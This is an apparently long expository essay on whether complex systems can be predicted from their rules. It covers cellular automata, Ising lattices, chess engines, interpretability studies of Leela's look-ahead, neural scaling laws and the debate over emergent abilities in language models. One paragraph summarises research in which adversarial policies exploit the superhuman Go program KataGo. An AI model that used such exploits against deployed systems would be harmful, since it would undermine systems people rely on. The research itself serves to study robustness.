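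The figure of 240 overstates how much anyone can predict, because some of the coarse versions keep almost no information about the original. Under Rule 110, for example, the sequence 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If 01010 becomes 1 and every other block of five cells becomes 0, the coarse row is all 0s after one step and stays that way. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this coarse version trivial. Their other coarse versions of Rule 110 discard only redundant information, so they are no simpler in the long run than the original. *Prediction* therefore exaggerates when it reports that Rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable when coarse-grained.

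Israeli and Goldenfeld's better example was a universal automaton with 14 cell values, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. The design leaves part of the rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by having cells keep their values. Grouping the cells in pairs then gave a four-valued automaton in which nothing ever changes. It correctly represents three kinds of permanent structure in the original and leaves out the complicated activity between them. So a system can be computationally irreducible and still have large-scale features that are easy to predict. Rule 146 would be a more striking case, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible.

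Israeli and Goldenfeld were surprised at how often the method worked. When they grouped cells in pairs, it succeeded for about a third of the 256 rules. It succeeded for roughly one in 16 million automata with randomly chosen four-valued rules. They think this is because the rule for a block contains no more information than the rule for a cell. The table for blocks of four has 4,096 entries, but the eight entries of the original rule determine all of them, so the table has many regularities that a projection can use. They conjecture that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale. They have numerical evidence but no proof, and some of the coarse versions they count as evidence are as empty as Rule 110's.

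### Averages that nobody can calculate

*More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) proved that even an average can be impossible to calculate from the local rules. The proof uses the Ising lattice, a standard model of a magnet, in which each point of an endless square grid holds a spin of 0 or 1. Each spin interacts only with its four neighbours, and the same pattern of interactions repeats across the grid. The average is the magnetization, the proportion of spins in state 1, when the grid is in its lowest-energy state.

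Blocks of spins can be designed to act as logic gates. When the spins along one edge of a block are fixed at chosen values, the block has its lowest energy if the opposite edge shows the correct output. Enough of these blocks can apply a cellular automaton's rule, with each layer of the grid holding the next generation. A magnetic field along the first row sets the starting state, and the lowest-energy state of the whole grid then records the automaton's entire history. If the automaton is universal, that history can include the run of any program.

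Gu and colleagues made the average depend on the program by adding large "magnifier" blocks, which fill with 1s if the cell they copy is alive and with 0s if it is dead. The magnetization then mostly reflects how many of the automaton's cells are alive, averaged over all time. That number can depend on what the program eventually does, so no general method can calculate the magnetization from the interactions and the field. They proved the same for correlations between spins.

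Like the other undecidability results, this one needs an infinite system, and Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists would regard any finite system as computable. They also note that many repeating lattices have known solutions. The proof uses interactions chosen to carry out a computation, so it doesn't show that any real magnet is unpredictable. Gu and colleagues conclude that a "theory of everything" might not be enough to derive large-scale laws. But the interactions and the field still determine the magnetization, so it is reducible to them in principle, and the proof gives no reason to add fundamental laws to physics.

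### Systems made of modules

Many systems are predictable because of how their parts are connected. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described a complex system as one with many parts whose interactions make it hard to infer the properties of the whole. In the face of such complexity, he wrote, "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist." But he thought most complex systems are hierarchies, built of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, and that this structure makes them much easier to understand.

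Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. Over short periods, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. Over long periods, it depends on the others only through their aggregate behavior.

*The Architecture of Complexity* gives the example of heat flowing through an insulated building whose rooms contain cubicles. Suppose one room has two cubicles at 24°C and 16°C, and the room next door has two at 12°C and 8°C. Heat passes easily through the thin partitions, so the first room soon settles at about 20°C and the second at about 10°C. Heat passes much more slowly through the wall between the rooms, but eventually both reach 15°C. Someone forecasting the first hour can therefore treat each room separately, while a forecast for the next day requires only the average temperature of each room. *What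 is a Systems Approach?* (2008) explains that this difference in rates allows a forecaster to ignore the individual interactions between the parts of different subsystems.

Simon also argued that hierarchies are common because complex systems form much faster from stable subassemblies. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time they add a part, Simon estimated that the second watchmaker would take about 4,000 times as long per watch, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. Simon suggested that complex organisms likewise evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms.

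Engineers create near decomposability on purpose. The designer of an adder, a circuit that adds numbers, treats each logic gate's output as a 0 or a 1. The exact voltage varies, but each gate responds only to whether its input is high or low, so small variations don't accumulate. The designer can therefore predict what the adder will do without simulating its electrons, and a programmer can predict what a program will do without thinking about the adder.

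Near decomposability comes in degrees. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes a continuum from fully decomposable systems to ones that can't be decomposed at all. A commentary with the same title as Simon's paper, *The architecture of complexity*, notes that real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon could only hope these were less important. *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that small differences in a chaotic system can have large effects, which makes it hard to separate the influence of one subsystem from that of another. This sensitivity limits how far ahead modular prediction works. A weak influence between subsystems can grow as errors do in the map 4x(1 − x), so it is safe to ignore only while its effects stay small.

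### Emergence as a cheaper description

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that people should claim emergence only when a system's organisation allows successful coarse-graining, meaning a new, more compact description that still predicts what the system will do. Fluids qualify because a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, can replace the position and momentum of every molecule. On their account, emergence doesn't have to be sudden or surprising.

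Researchers had usually called a language model's ability emergent because it appeared abruptly in larger models or because nobody had trained the model for it. Krakauer and colleagues think neither reason is enough. The molecules of a gas are nearly identical and follow simple rules, so any large-scale order must come from their interactions. Training, however, adjusts every weight in a network individually to fit an enormous amount of text, and a new ability might consist of many separately learned fragments. To show emergence, researchers would have to look inside the network and find a small set of variables that explain the ability without reference to individual weights. A scaling law, which predicts a network's loss from its size, data or computing power, is a large-scale regularity, but it doesn't identify any such variables.

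The closest case Krakauer and colleagues discuss is a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It appeared to have formed an internal model of the board, which would be the kind of compact description they want. But a later study suggested that this model was a large "bag of heuristics". Krakauer and colleagues also see only weak evidence that the network used the model to predict legal moves.

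They conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is provocative but "incomplete". They distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, by which they mean using a few compact ideas to solve a wide range of problems quickly and with few resources. A calculator is very capable, but it cannot adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. They think language models show emergent capability at best.

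The question remains open, because they don't claim to have shown that compact internal descriptions are absent. Better test scores alone wouldn't settle it, because their criterion concerns how a network gets its answers. Their conclusion about intelligence depends partly on their definition. A network that solved problems in every field by brute force would not be intelligent in their sense. It could still have general intelligence, which doesn't depend on how much effort the solutions take.

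For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence makes prediction easier, whereas Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if people can derive it only by simulation. The two definitions classify patterns in the Game of Life in opposite ways. A lone glider's position is not weakly emergent, but the glider is a good candidate for emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, because anyone who knows its position, direction and current shape can predict its path without applying the rules to each cell. The R-pentomino, Bedau's example of weak emergence, has no known description that makes this possible.

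A single system can have some properties that can be predicted only by simulating it and others that can be predicted without doing so. If Rule 146 is as irreducible as it appears, the state of a single cell far in the future is weakly emergent, while the shrinking of a long run of 1s has a short description. Someone who says that intelligence is emergent could therefore mean either that a compact theory of it exists or that engineers will have to build and run the system to find out what it does.

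## Can a chess program's play be predicted from its rules?

The programmers of a traditional chess program know every rule it follows because they wrote them, but in most positions they still have to run the program to find out what it will play. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, divides such programs into three parts. One lists the legal moves, another searches through sequences of moves, and the third, the evaluation function, is a formula or network that scores a position without searching further. The simplest evaluation functions only count the pieces on each side. Better ones also score features such as pawn structure, king safety and how freely the pieces can move. Programmers once chose the numbers for these scores by hand, but now mostly leave them to automatic tuning.

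### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Programmers measure search depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. The table shows Marsland's example of a three-ply search, in which each player always has two moves to choose from. The program moves, the opponent replies, the program moves again, and the evaluation function scores the resulting position from the program's point of view.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Scores after the program's next move | Higher score |
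|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 5, 4 | 5 |
| A | A2 | 6, 1 | 6 |
| B | B1 | 9, 7 | 9 |
| B | B2 | 3, 2 | 3 |

Minimax search works backward from these scores. It takes the highest score when the program is to move and the lowest when the opponent is to move, because it assumes the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program. After A, the opponent chooses A1, because 5 is lower than 6, so A is worth 5. After B, the opponent chooses B2, so B is worth 3. The program therefore plays A, although the highest score in the table comes after B.

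Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer but skips positions that cannot affect it. Once the program has found that A1 is worth 5, it scores the first position after A2 and gets a 6. A2 must then be worth at least 6, so the opponent would prefer A1, and the program can skip the other position after A2. This leaves seven of the eight positions to score. The program would skip more if it looked at B2 before B1. It would then find that B is worth at most 3, which is already worse than A, and skip both positions after B1, scoring only five positions in total.

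A search of a tree this size has to score at least five end positions. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in the 1970s that, with W moves in every position and a depth of D plies, the minimum is W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. Here that is 2² + 2¹ − 1 = 5. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so a ten-ply search without pruning has 35¹⁰ end positions, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵. Ideal pruning cuts this to 2 × 35⁵ − 1, or about 10⁸. At a million positions a second, the unpruned search would take about 87 years and the pruned search less than two minutes.

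Ideal pruning requires the program to try the best move first every time, which it can't do without having already found that move. But good guesses come close. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, tested the tournament chess program Phoenix. In positions where one good move was enough to end the search, the first move Phoenix tried usually did so about 90% of the time or more. They also list published measurements for four chess programs, which searched between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum number of positions.

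### Is there a cheaper way to find the move?

Knuth and Moore's minimum comes from having to prove two things. To establish that a position is worth 5, someone has to show that the program can get at least 5 whatever the opponent does, and that the opponent can hold it to 5 whatever the program does. The first proof requires considering one good move at each of the program's turns and every possible reply, and the second requires the reverse. In a ten-ply chess search, each proof involves examining 35⁵ positions, one of which is common to both. Anyone who predicts the program's choice by working out minimax values has to do this work too.

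The minimum rests on assumptions that chess doesn't quite meet. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, so a program can store its results and reuse them. Plaat and colleagues found that this made the minimum for a nine-ply chess search about four times smaller, and that an ideal search could be smaller still. The proof also assumes that the score of one position gives no information about the score of the next. In chess, a player who can recapture a queen nearly always should, and a forecaster who knows that can predict the recapture without any search.

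In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, for chess generalised to boards of any size, every method of deciding who wins takes exponential time in the worst case. Unlike the results about Rule 110, this theorem does not depend on an unproved conjecture. But it concerns perfect play, and a program that stops after ten plies has a much easier task. It also does not apply to the ordinary board, where a table could in principle list the best move in every position, though it would be too large for anyone to build. So nobody has proved that finding a particular program's next move requires running its search, but no known general method is always right and takes much less computation.

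Some methods take less computation and are often right. Google DeepMind trained a network on the evaluations of Stockfish, one of the strongest search-based engines, and then let it choose moves without searching. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess, around grandmaster level. The network can therefore estimate from the board alone much of what a search would find. But Stockfish first had to search an enormous number of positions to provide the training data. Approximate predictions are also of limited use for forecasting a whole game. A forecaster who got each move right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would have about a 1.5% chance of predicting forty in a row.

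The best way to predict the program exactly is to run a copy of it. But in tournament conditions, two copies may choose different moves in the same position, because engines stop searching when their time runs out and divide the work among processors whose timing varies.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote in

Opponents sometimes notice habits in a chess program that its programmers never explicitly coded. In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled a chess programmer's complaint that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually expect to chase the queen around the board. Dennett pointed out that nothing in the program stated this aim, and he called the habit emergent in an innocent sense. A plausible cause is an evaluation function that rewarded mobility, since a queen can reach many more squares once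 it leaves its starting position.

The programmer's description is a coarse-graining of the program's play. It leaves out nearly everything about how the program chooses a move, but it helps an opponent predict what will happen without doing the search. It isn't detailed enough to predict which square the queen will go to, and it is right only most of the time.

The horizon effect is more damaging. A fixed-depth search ignores everything after its last ply, so if the program can delay a loss beyond that point, it scores the position as if the loss had been avoided. Marsland gives an example in which a white bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal and the queen cannot be saved. Black can block the diagonal with a pawn, White's bishop takes the pawn, and Black blocks again with another. Doing this with four pawns takes eight plies. An eight-ply search may therefore treat the queen as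 saved at the expense of four pawns, when Black will actually lose the pawns and the queen.

A program may throw pawns away, though nobody programs it to, because it combines a depth limit with an evaluation function that gives a doomed queen its full value. Anyone who understands this can predict that any program with a similar limit will sometimes do the same, but finding out exactly when still requires a search. Programmers reduce the problem with quiescence search, which continues past the limit until the position has no captures or other violent moves left to resolve. In Marsland's example, a quiescence search that follows only captures is not enough, and he reports that every program of the time suffered from the effect to some degree.

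Endgame databases use no evaluation function, so their rules are simpler, but they produce stranger behaviour. To build one, a computer takes a small set of pieces, finds every checkmate, and works backward. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and those left unmarked are draws.

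The results surprised experts, many of whom had thought that a king and two bishops could not generally beat a king and knight. A database that Ken Thompson built in the 1980s showed that they can, in up to 66 moves. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a win with king, rook and knight against king and two knights that takes 243 moves to capture a piece. In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a seven-piece ending in which the capture takes 517 moves. Tournament players could not use these wins, because the rules allow either side to claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands Stiller's winning line no better than someone who learned the game yesterday.

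Anyone with the database can predict perfect play in these endings by looking it up, but nobody can explain that play in terms a player could use. Traffic jams, by contrast, are easy to explain afterwards but hard to predict in detail. Nobody has yet found a short explanation of the 517 moves. One may exist, or the database may be the only complete explanation.

### Depth and strength

A chess program's strength is much easier to predict than its moves. Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon, played versions of Belle against one another that differed only in search depth. In his 1982 results, the rating rose from about 1235 at four plies to about 2330 at nine, an average of a little over 200 points per ply. A 200-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. The gains shrank with depth, from more than 300 points for the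 fifth ply to about 120 for the ninth.

Ernst Heinz later repeated this kind of experiment with far more games and confirmed that each extra ply is worth less than the one before. In *The Impact of Search Depth on Chess Playing Strength* (2013), Diogo Ferreira tested the engine Houdini at depths of 6 to 20 plies and estimated a gain of about 66 points per ply, or an expected score of about 59%. This figure is hard to compare with the earlier one, because modern engines skip most moves and search a few much further than the stated depth. Matches between versions of the same program may also exaggerate differences in strength. People can confidently predict that a deeper search will help, but they have to measure how much, since nobody has derived either figure from the rules of chess.

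Around 1980, Dana Nau showed that in some artificial games, searching deeper makes a program more likely to choose a bad move. In the best known of these games, each final position is randomly a win or a loss, independently of the others.

A small calculation shows how searching deeper can increase error. Suppose that every position has two moves, that 62% of positions are wins for the player to move, and that the evaluation function misjudges 10% of positions at whatever depth the search stops. With random results, 62% is the proportion that stays the same from one level to the next. If both moves lose, a mistake about either makes the position look like a win, so the error rate is 19%. If exactly one move wins, the rate is 9%, and if both win, it is 1%. These three cases make up about 38%, 47% and 15% of positions, so searching one ply raises the average error from 10% to 11.7%. A second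 ply raises it to 14.1%.

Chess mostly avoids this problem because neighbouring positions resemble each other. A player who is a rook ahead is usually winning after most of the available moves. If both moves in the example always had the same result, two plies of search would cut the error from 10% to less than 4%, because a won position would look lost only if the evaluation function made several mistakes at once. Judea Pearl suggested another reason, which is that real games contain traps that end the game early, and a deep search can find these with certainty instead of estimating. But *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), by Nau and colleagues, reports that two ordinary chess endgames contain positions where a deeper search makes the decision worse.

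### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky argued in two 2008 essays, *Belief in Intelligence* and *Expected Creative Surprises*, that a person can be sure a stronger player will win without foreseeing the moves. If he could predict exactly where the world champion Garry Kasparov would move, he could play as well as Kasparov. He can't play that well, so he can't predict the moves exactly, but he can still be confident that Kasparov would beat an amateur. He compared Kasparov with an imaginary player who picks moves at random, using the probabilities Yudkowsky would assign to Kasparov's moves. He would be equally unsure about each player's next move, but he would expect the random one to lose.

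The first step needs qualifying, because someone with a copy of a program and enough computing time can predict its moves without being any good at chess. But the main claim holds up well in chess, because ratings summarise the results of thousands of games. As of April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, the leading open-source engine built around a neural network. The gap implies an expected score of about 77% for Stockfish. Since engines at this level draw many of their games, predicting that Stockfish will win is safer for a long match than for a single game.

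A rating is also a poor guide to how a player will do against an opponent unlike those it has met before. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat any human in normal play, yet amateurs could easily beat the same program. Anyone relying on KataGo's record would have confidently predicted the wrong winner, even though the goal of the game was fixed.

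Outside games, a forecaster also has to know what the other party is trying to do. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he expects to arrive at the airport because he knows where his friend means to go and trusts that the friend knows the way. If he knew only that the driver was very skilled, he couldn't predict the destination. Chess programmers give checkmate the highest score, and anybody can check the final position. With a task like running a company well, people may disagree about what counts as success, and they have few comparable trials from which to judge skill. Yudkowsky's argument still supports the prediction that a very capable agent will probably get what it is aiming for, but a forecaster can predict a specific outcome this way only if he knows the aim.

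### Do chess networks look ahead?

Leela's network learned to choose moves through training, not from rules its programmers wrote. The network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a separate search uses both to explore the game. Training adjusts the weights so that the proposals match the moves the search chose in games Leela played against itself. Researchers can also switch off the search, and the network then chooses each move in a single pass through its layers, so any looking ahead has to happen inside the network.

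Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for look-ahead in a version of Leela's network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each square of the board, so the researchers could study one square at a time. They began with 900,000 chess puzzles and discarded those that a weaker network could solve, which might need no look-ahead, and those that Leela got wrong, leaving about 22,500. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count these as the first, second and third moves.

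The researchers then ran Leela on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece added or removed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They copied the activations of one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much this reduced Leela's preference for the correct first move. If copying the activations of the square where the third move lands reduced that preference, Leela was probably using information about that future move.

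Copying that square in a middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. (The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) Copying the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, not counting the altered square and the square where the first move lands, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

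Jenner and colleagues also examined the attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between squares. One head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. They also trained a probe, a small model that predicts the third move from the network's activations. It correctly predicted where the third move would land 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

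This is good evidence that the network sometimes uses information about its own future moves, but it does not show how much of Leela's strength comes from doing so. The researchers chose difficult puzzles. In 83% of them, compared with only 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed. The researchers also tested only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives.

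A critic argued that the network could have learned patterns spanning several moves without learning a general method of calculation. He tested the network on 1,895 composed problems with only one winning move, and it chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. It did better on longer checkmates than on shorter ones, whereas people who calculate find longer ones harder. It estimated its chance of winning at only about 40% in the mating problems it solved, compared with about 30% in those it missed. If it had calculated all the way to checkmate, its estimate should have been close to 100%.

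These results count against the idea that the network usually solves such problems by calculating to the end. As the critic accepted, they are weaker evidence against the network looking ahead at all, because it may have guessed many of the right first moves in problems that were too hard for it. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude lucky guesses by removing puzzles that the weaker network could solve. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that relies mostly on stored patterns and looks a few moves ahead in some positions.

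Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer lines. The square of the fifth move also affected the network's choice of first move, and a probe could detect the seventh move slightly better than chance. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found carried information back from these later moves too. It responded to similar patterns whether they occurred early or late in the line, which suggests a reusable mechanism. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network had no clear preference between two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other. The network therefore seems to weigh alternatives, but Cruz could not say whether this is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

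*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* gives a reason for caution about such methods. It studies how DeepMind's searchless network represents pins, in which a piece cannot legally move because it shields its king. Altering the activations along a direction associated with pins changed the network's evaluation, but a control direction with a broader meaning had a larger effect, and the recommended move rarely changed. A large effect inside a network may therefore make little difference to what it plays. This does not refute the findings about Leela, which concern a different network and measure the odds of the correct move directly.

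A network may find the right move internally and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if its calculation stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. In a set of 8,648, 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. The signs of look-ahead were still present, though somewhat weaker. In 97% of cases, the network's estimate of the winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

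Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers shift the network toward safe play, which is usually sensible but fails when the winning move is a sacrifice. They altered the activations in a late layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The altered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than restore lost answers. It made the network play more aggressively, which tends to work well in puzzles. The experiment therefore supports the idea that caution causes many of these failures, but it doesn't identify the exact mechanism.

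The training objective did not cause this failure. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it devoted an average of 93% of its effort to the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network toward the solution. Someone who knew the objective and knew that the network could look ahead might still have failed to predict the network's move.

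In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how a newer Leela network chooses its moves. They approximated its layers with a large set of features, many of which have a meaning that chess players can recognise, such as "an enemy rook defends this square". The features behind the network's top two moves in a position overlapped by only about 7% on average. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing a White pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate raised the checkmate's probability to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues traced the low probability of the checkmate in the original position to features that overvalued White's defence.

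That explanation covers a single position, and they found it only after seeing what the network did. A traditional program is easier to predict here. If it tries every legal move and scores checkmate highest, it will always play a checkmate available in one move, and anyone who has read its rules can know this without running it.

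## Can a large neural network's abilities be predicted from smaller ones?

A large language model has no such written rules to read, but its developers can train smaller models first and extrapolate from them. Extrapolation works very well for the loss but is much less reliable for abilities such as arithmetic or programming, which are usually what people want to know about.

### Scaling laws for loss

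The best-known scaling law for a network's loss comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the loss L with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model, nearly all of them weights. D is the number of tokens the model trains on, a token being a word or a piece of one. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly how a person will continue a sentence. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, α at 0.34, B at 410.7 and β at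 0.28. Because the exponents are so small, doubling the size of a model divides the size term by only about 1.27.

Two of DeepMind's models illustrate the formula. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so both models needed a similar number, between 5 and 6 × 10²³. For Gopher, the size term is 0.052 and the data term is 0.251, which gives a loss of 1.993. For Chinchilla, the terms are 0.084 and 0.163, and the loss is 1.937. The formula therefore predicts a lower loss for the smaller model, and Chinchilla did perform better. A loss of 1.937 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 14%.

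This is a drastic coarse-graining, because it replaces billions of weights with two numbers, N and D. Nobody has derived the constants from the local rules of the network or of gradient descent. Researchers measure them instead, much as traffic engineers measured the density at which highways jam. The constants can change with the kind of network or the training data.

### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

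OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the most famous example of such a forecast. OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to the losses of smaller models, which were trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Here C is the computing power used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. The formula very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results.

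OpenAI also tried to predict a model's ability to solve HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the proportion of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) over a group of problems was roughly αC^(−k), where C is computing power and α and k are positive constants. For a small model that typically solves a problem 5% of the time, −log(pass rate) is about 3.0. If k were 0.2, a thousand times more computing power would reduce this to 0.75, a pass rate of 47%.

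OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph covers only the third easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. According to OpenAI, its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

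OpenAI made these forecasts in advance, so they are better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But a pass rate close to zero is nearly impossible to measure, so OpenAI used only problems that each of the smaller models solved at least once in many attempts. The forecasts therefore covered only how much better GPT-4 would be at problems the smaller models could already sometimes solve. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

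OpenAI also reported a trend that would have misled a forecaster. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was a good idea, when the result suggests the opposite answer. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this test, but GPT-4 did much better than any of them.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that seemed impossible to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays near random guessing and then rises steeply. (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's definition of emergence requires a compact description of the system rather than a jump.) The table gives some examples from the 2022 paper, with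 the smallest model that clearly had each ability.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

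The last example misled experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that its architecture or the way it learned from text might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, a much larger model of the same general kind as GPT-3, later scored well above chance.

A model's abilities also depend on its training. Wei and colleagues counted 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not. They suspected that better training data was part of the reason. Researchers first found that training a model on examples of instructions helped it to follow new ones only if it had at least 68 billion parameters, but others soon got the same effect with 11 billion. To predict when an ability will appear, a forecaster therefore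 has to know how developers will train the model as well as how big it will be.

### Does the choice of metric create the jumps?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

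| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column falls steadily as the model improves. The last column barely changes as per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.7, then increases sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets 0.1% of answers exactly right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, which would make it appear to lack the ability.

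Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by asking four models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The share of exact answers jumped at the largest size. When they instead counted how many tokens needed changing to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest models gave exact answers more often than chance would explain. Longer answers had much lower scores, as the theory predicts. This may be why Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3 needed to be larger to handle longer numbers.

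Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent on it appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question the highest probability. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers use those two metrics, because the most common metrics would account for most of the cases anyway. A more direct test used LaMDA's answers to multiple-choice questions. The jumps disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score, which takes into account the probability the model gave each option.

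Schaeffer and his co-authors also created jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that metrics produced all the jumps that others had reported. They explicitly did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

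### What the argument about metrics leaves standing

People who use a model often care about the exact answer. A program with one wrong symbol may not run, and an answer of 1,412 instead of 9,412 has one wrong digit but is off by 8,000. For these users, a model that goes from 0.1% to 90% exact answers has gained a new ability, even if its accuracy on each token rose gradually.

Under this argument, researchers can forecast the jump by extrapolating the per-token accuracy and then raising it to the power of the answer's length in tokens. But a small error in the extrapolated accuracy becomes a large error in the forecast. For an answer of 100 tokens, a per-token accuracy of 0.98 gives 13% exact answers, and 0.99 gives 37%. The calculation also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledged is not really true.

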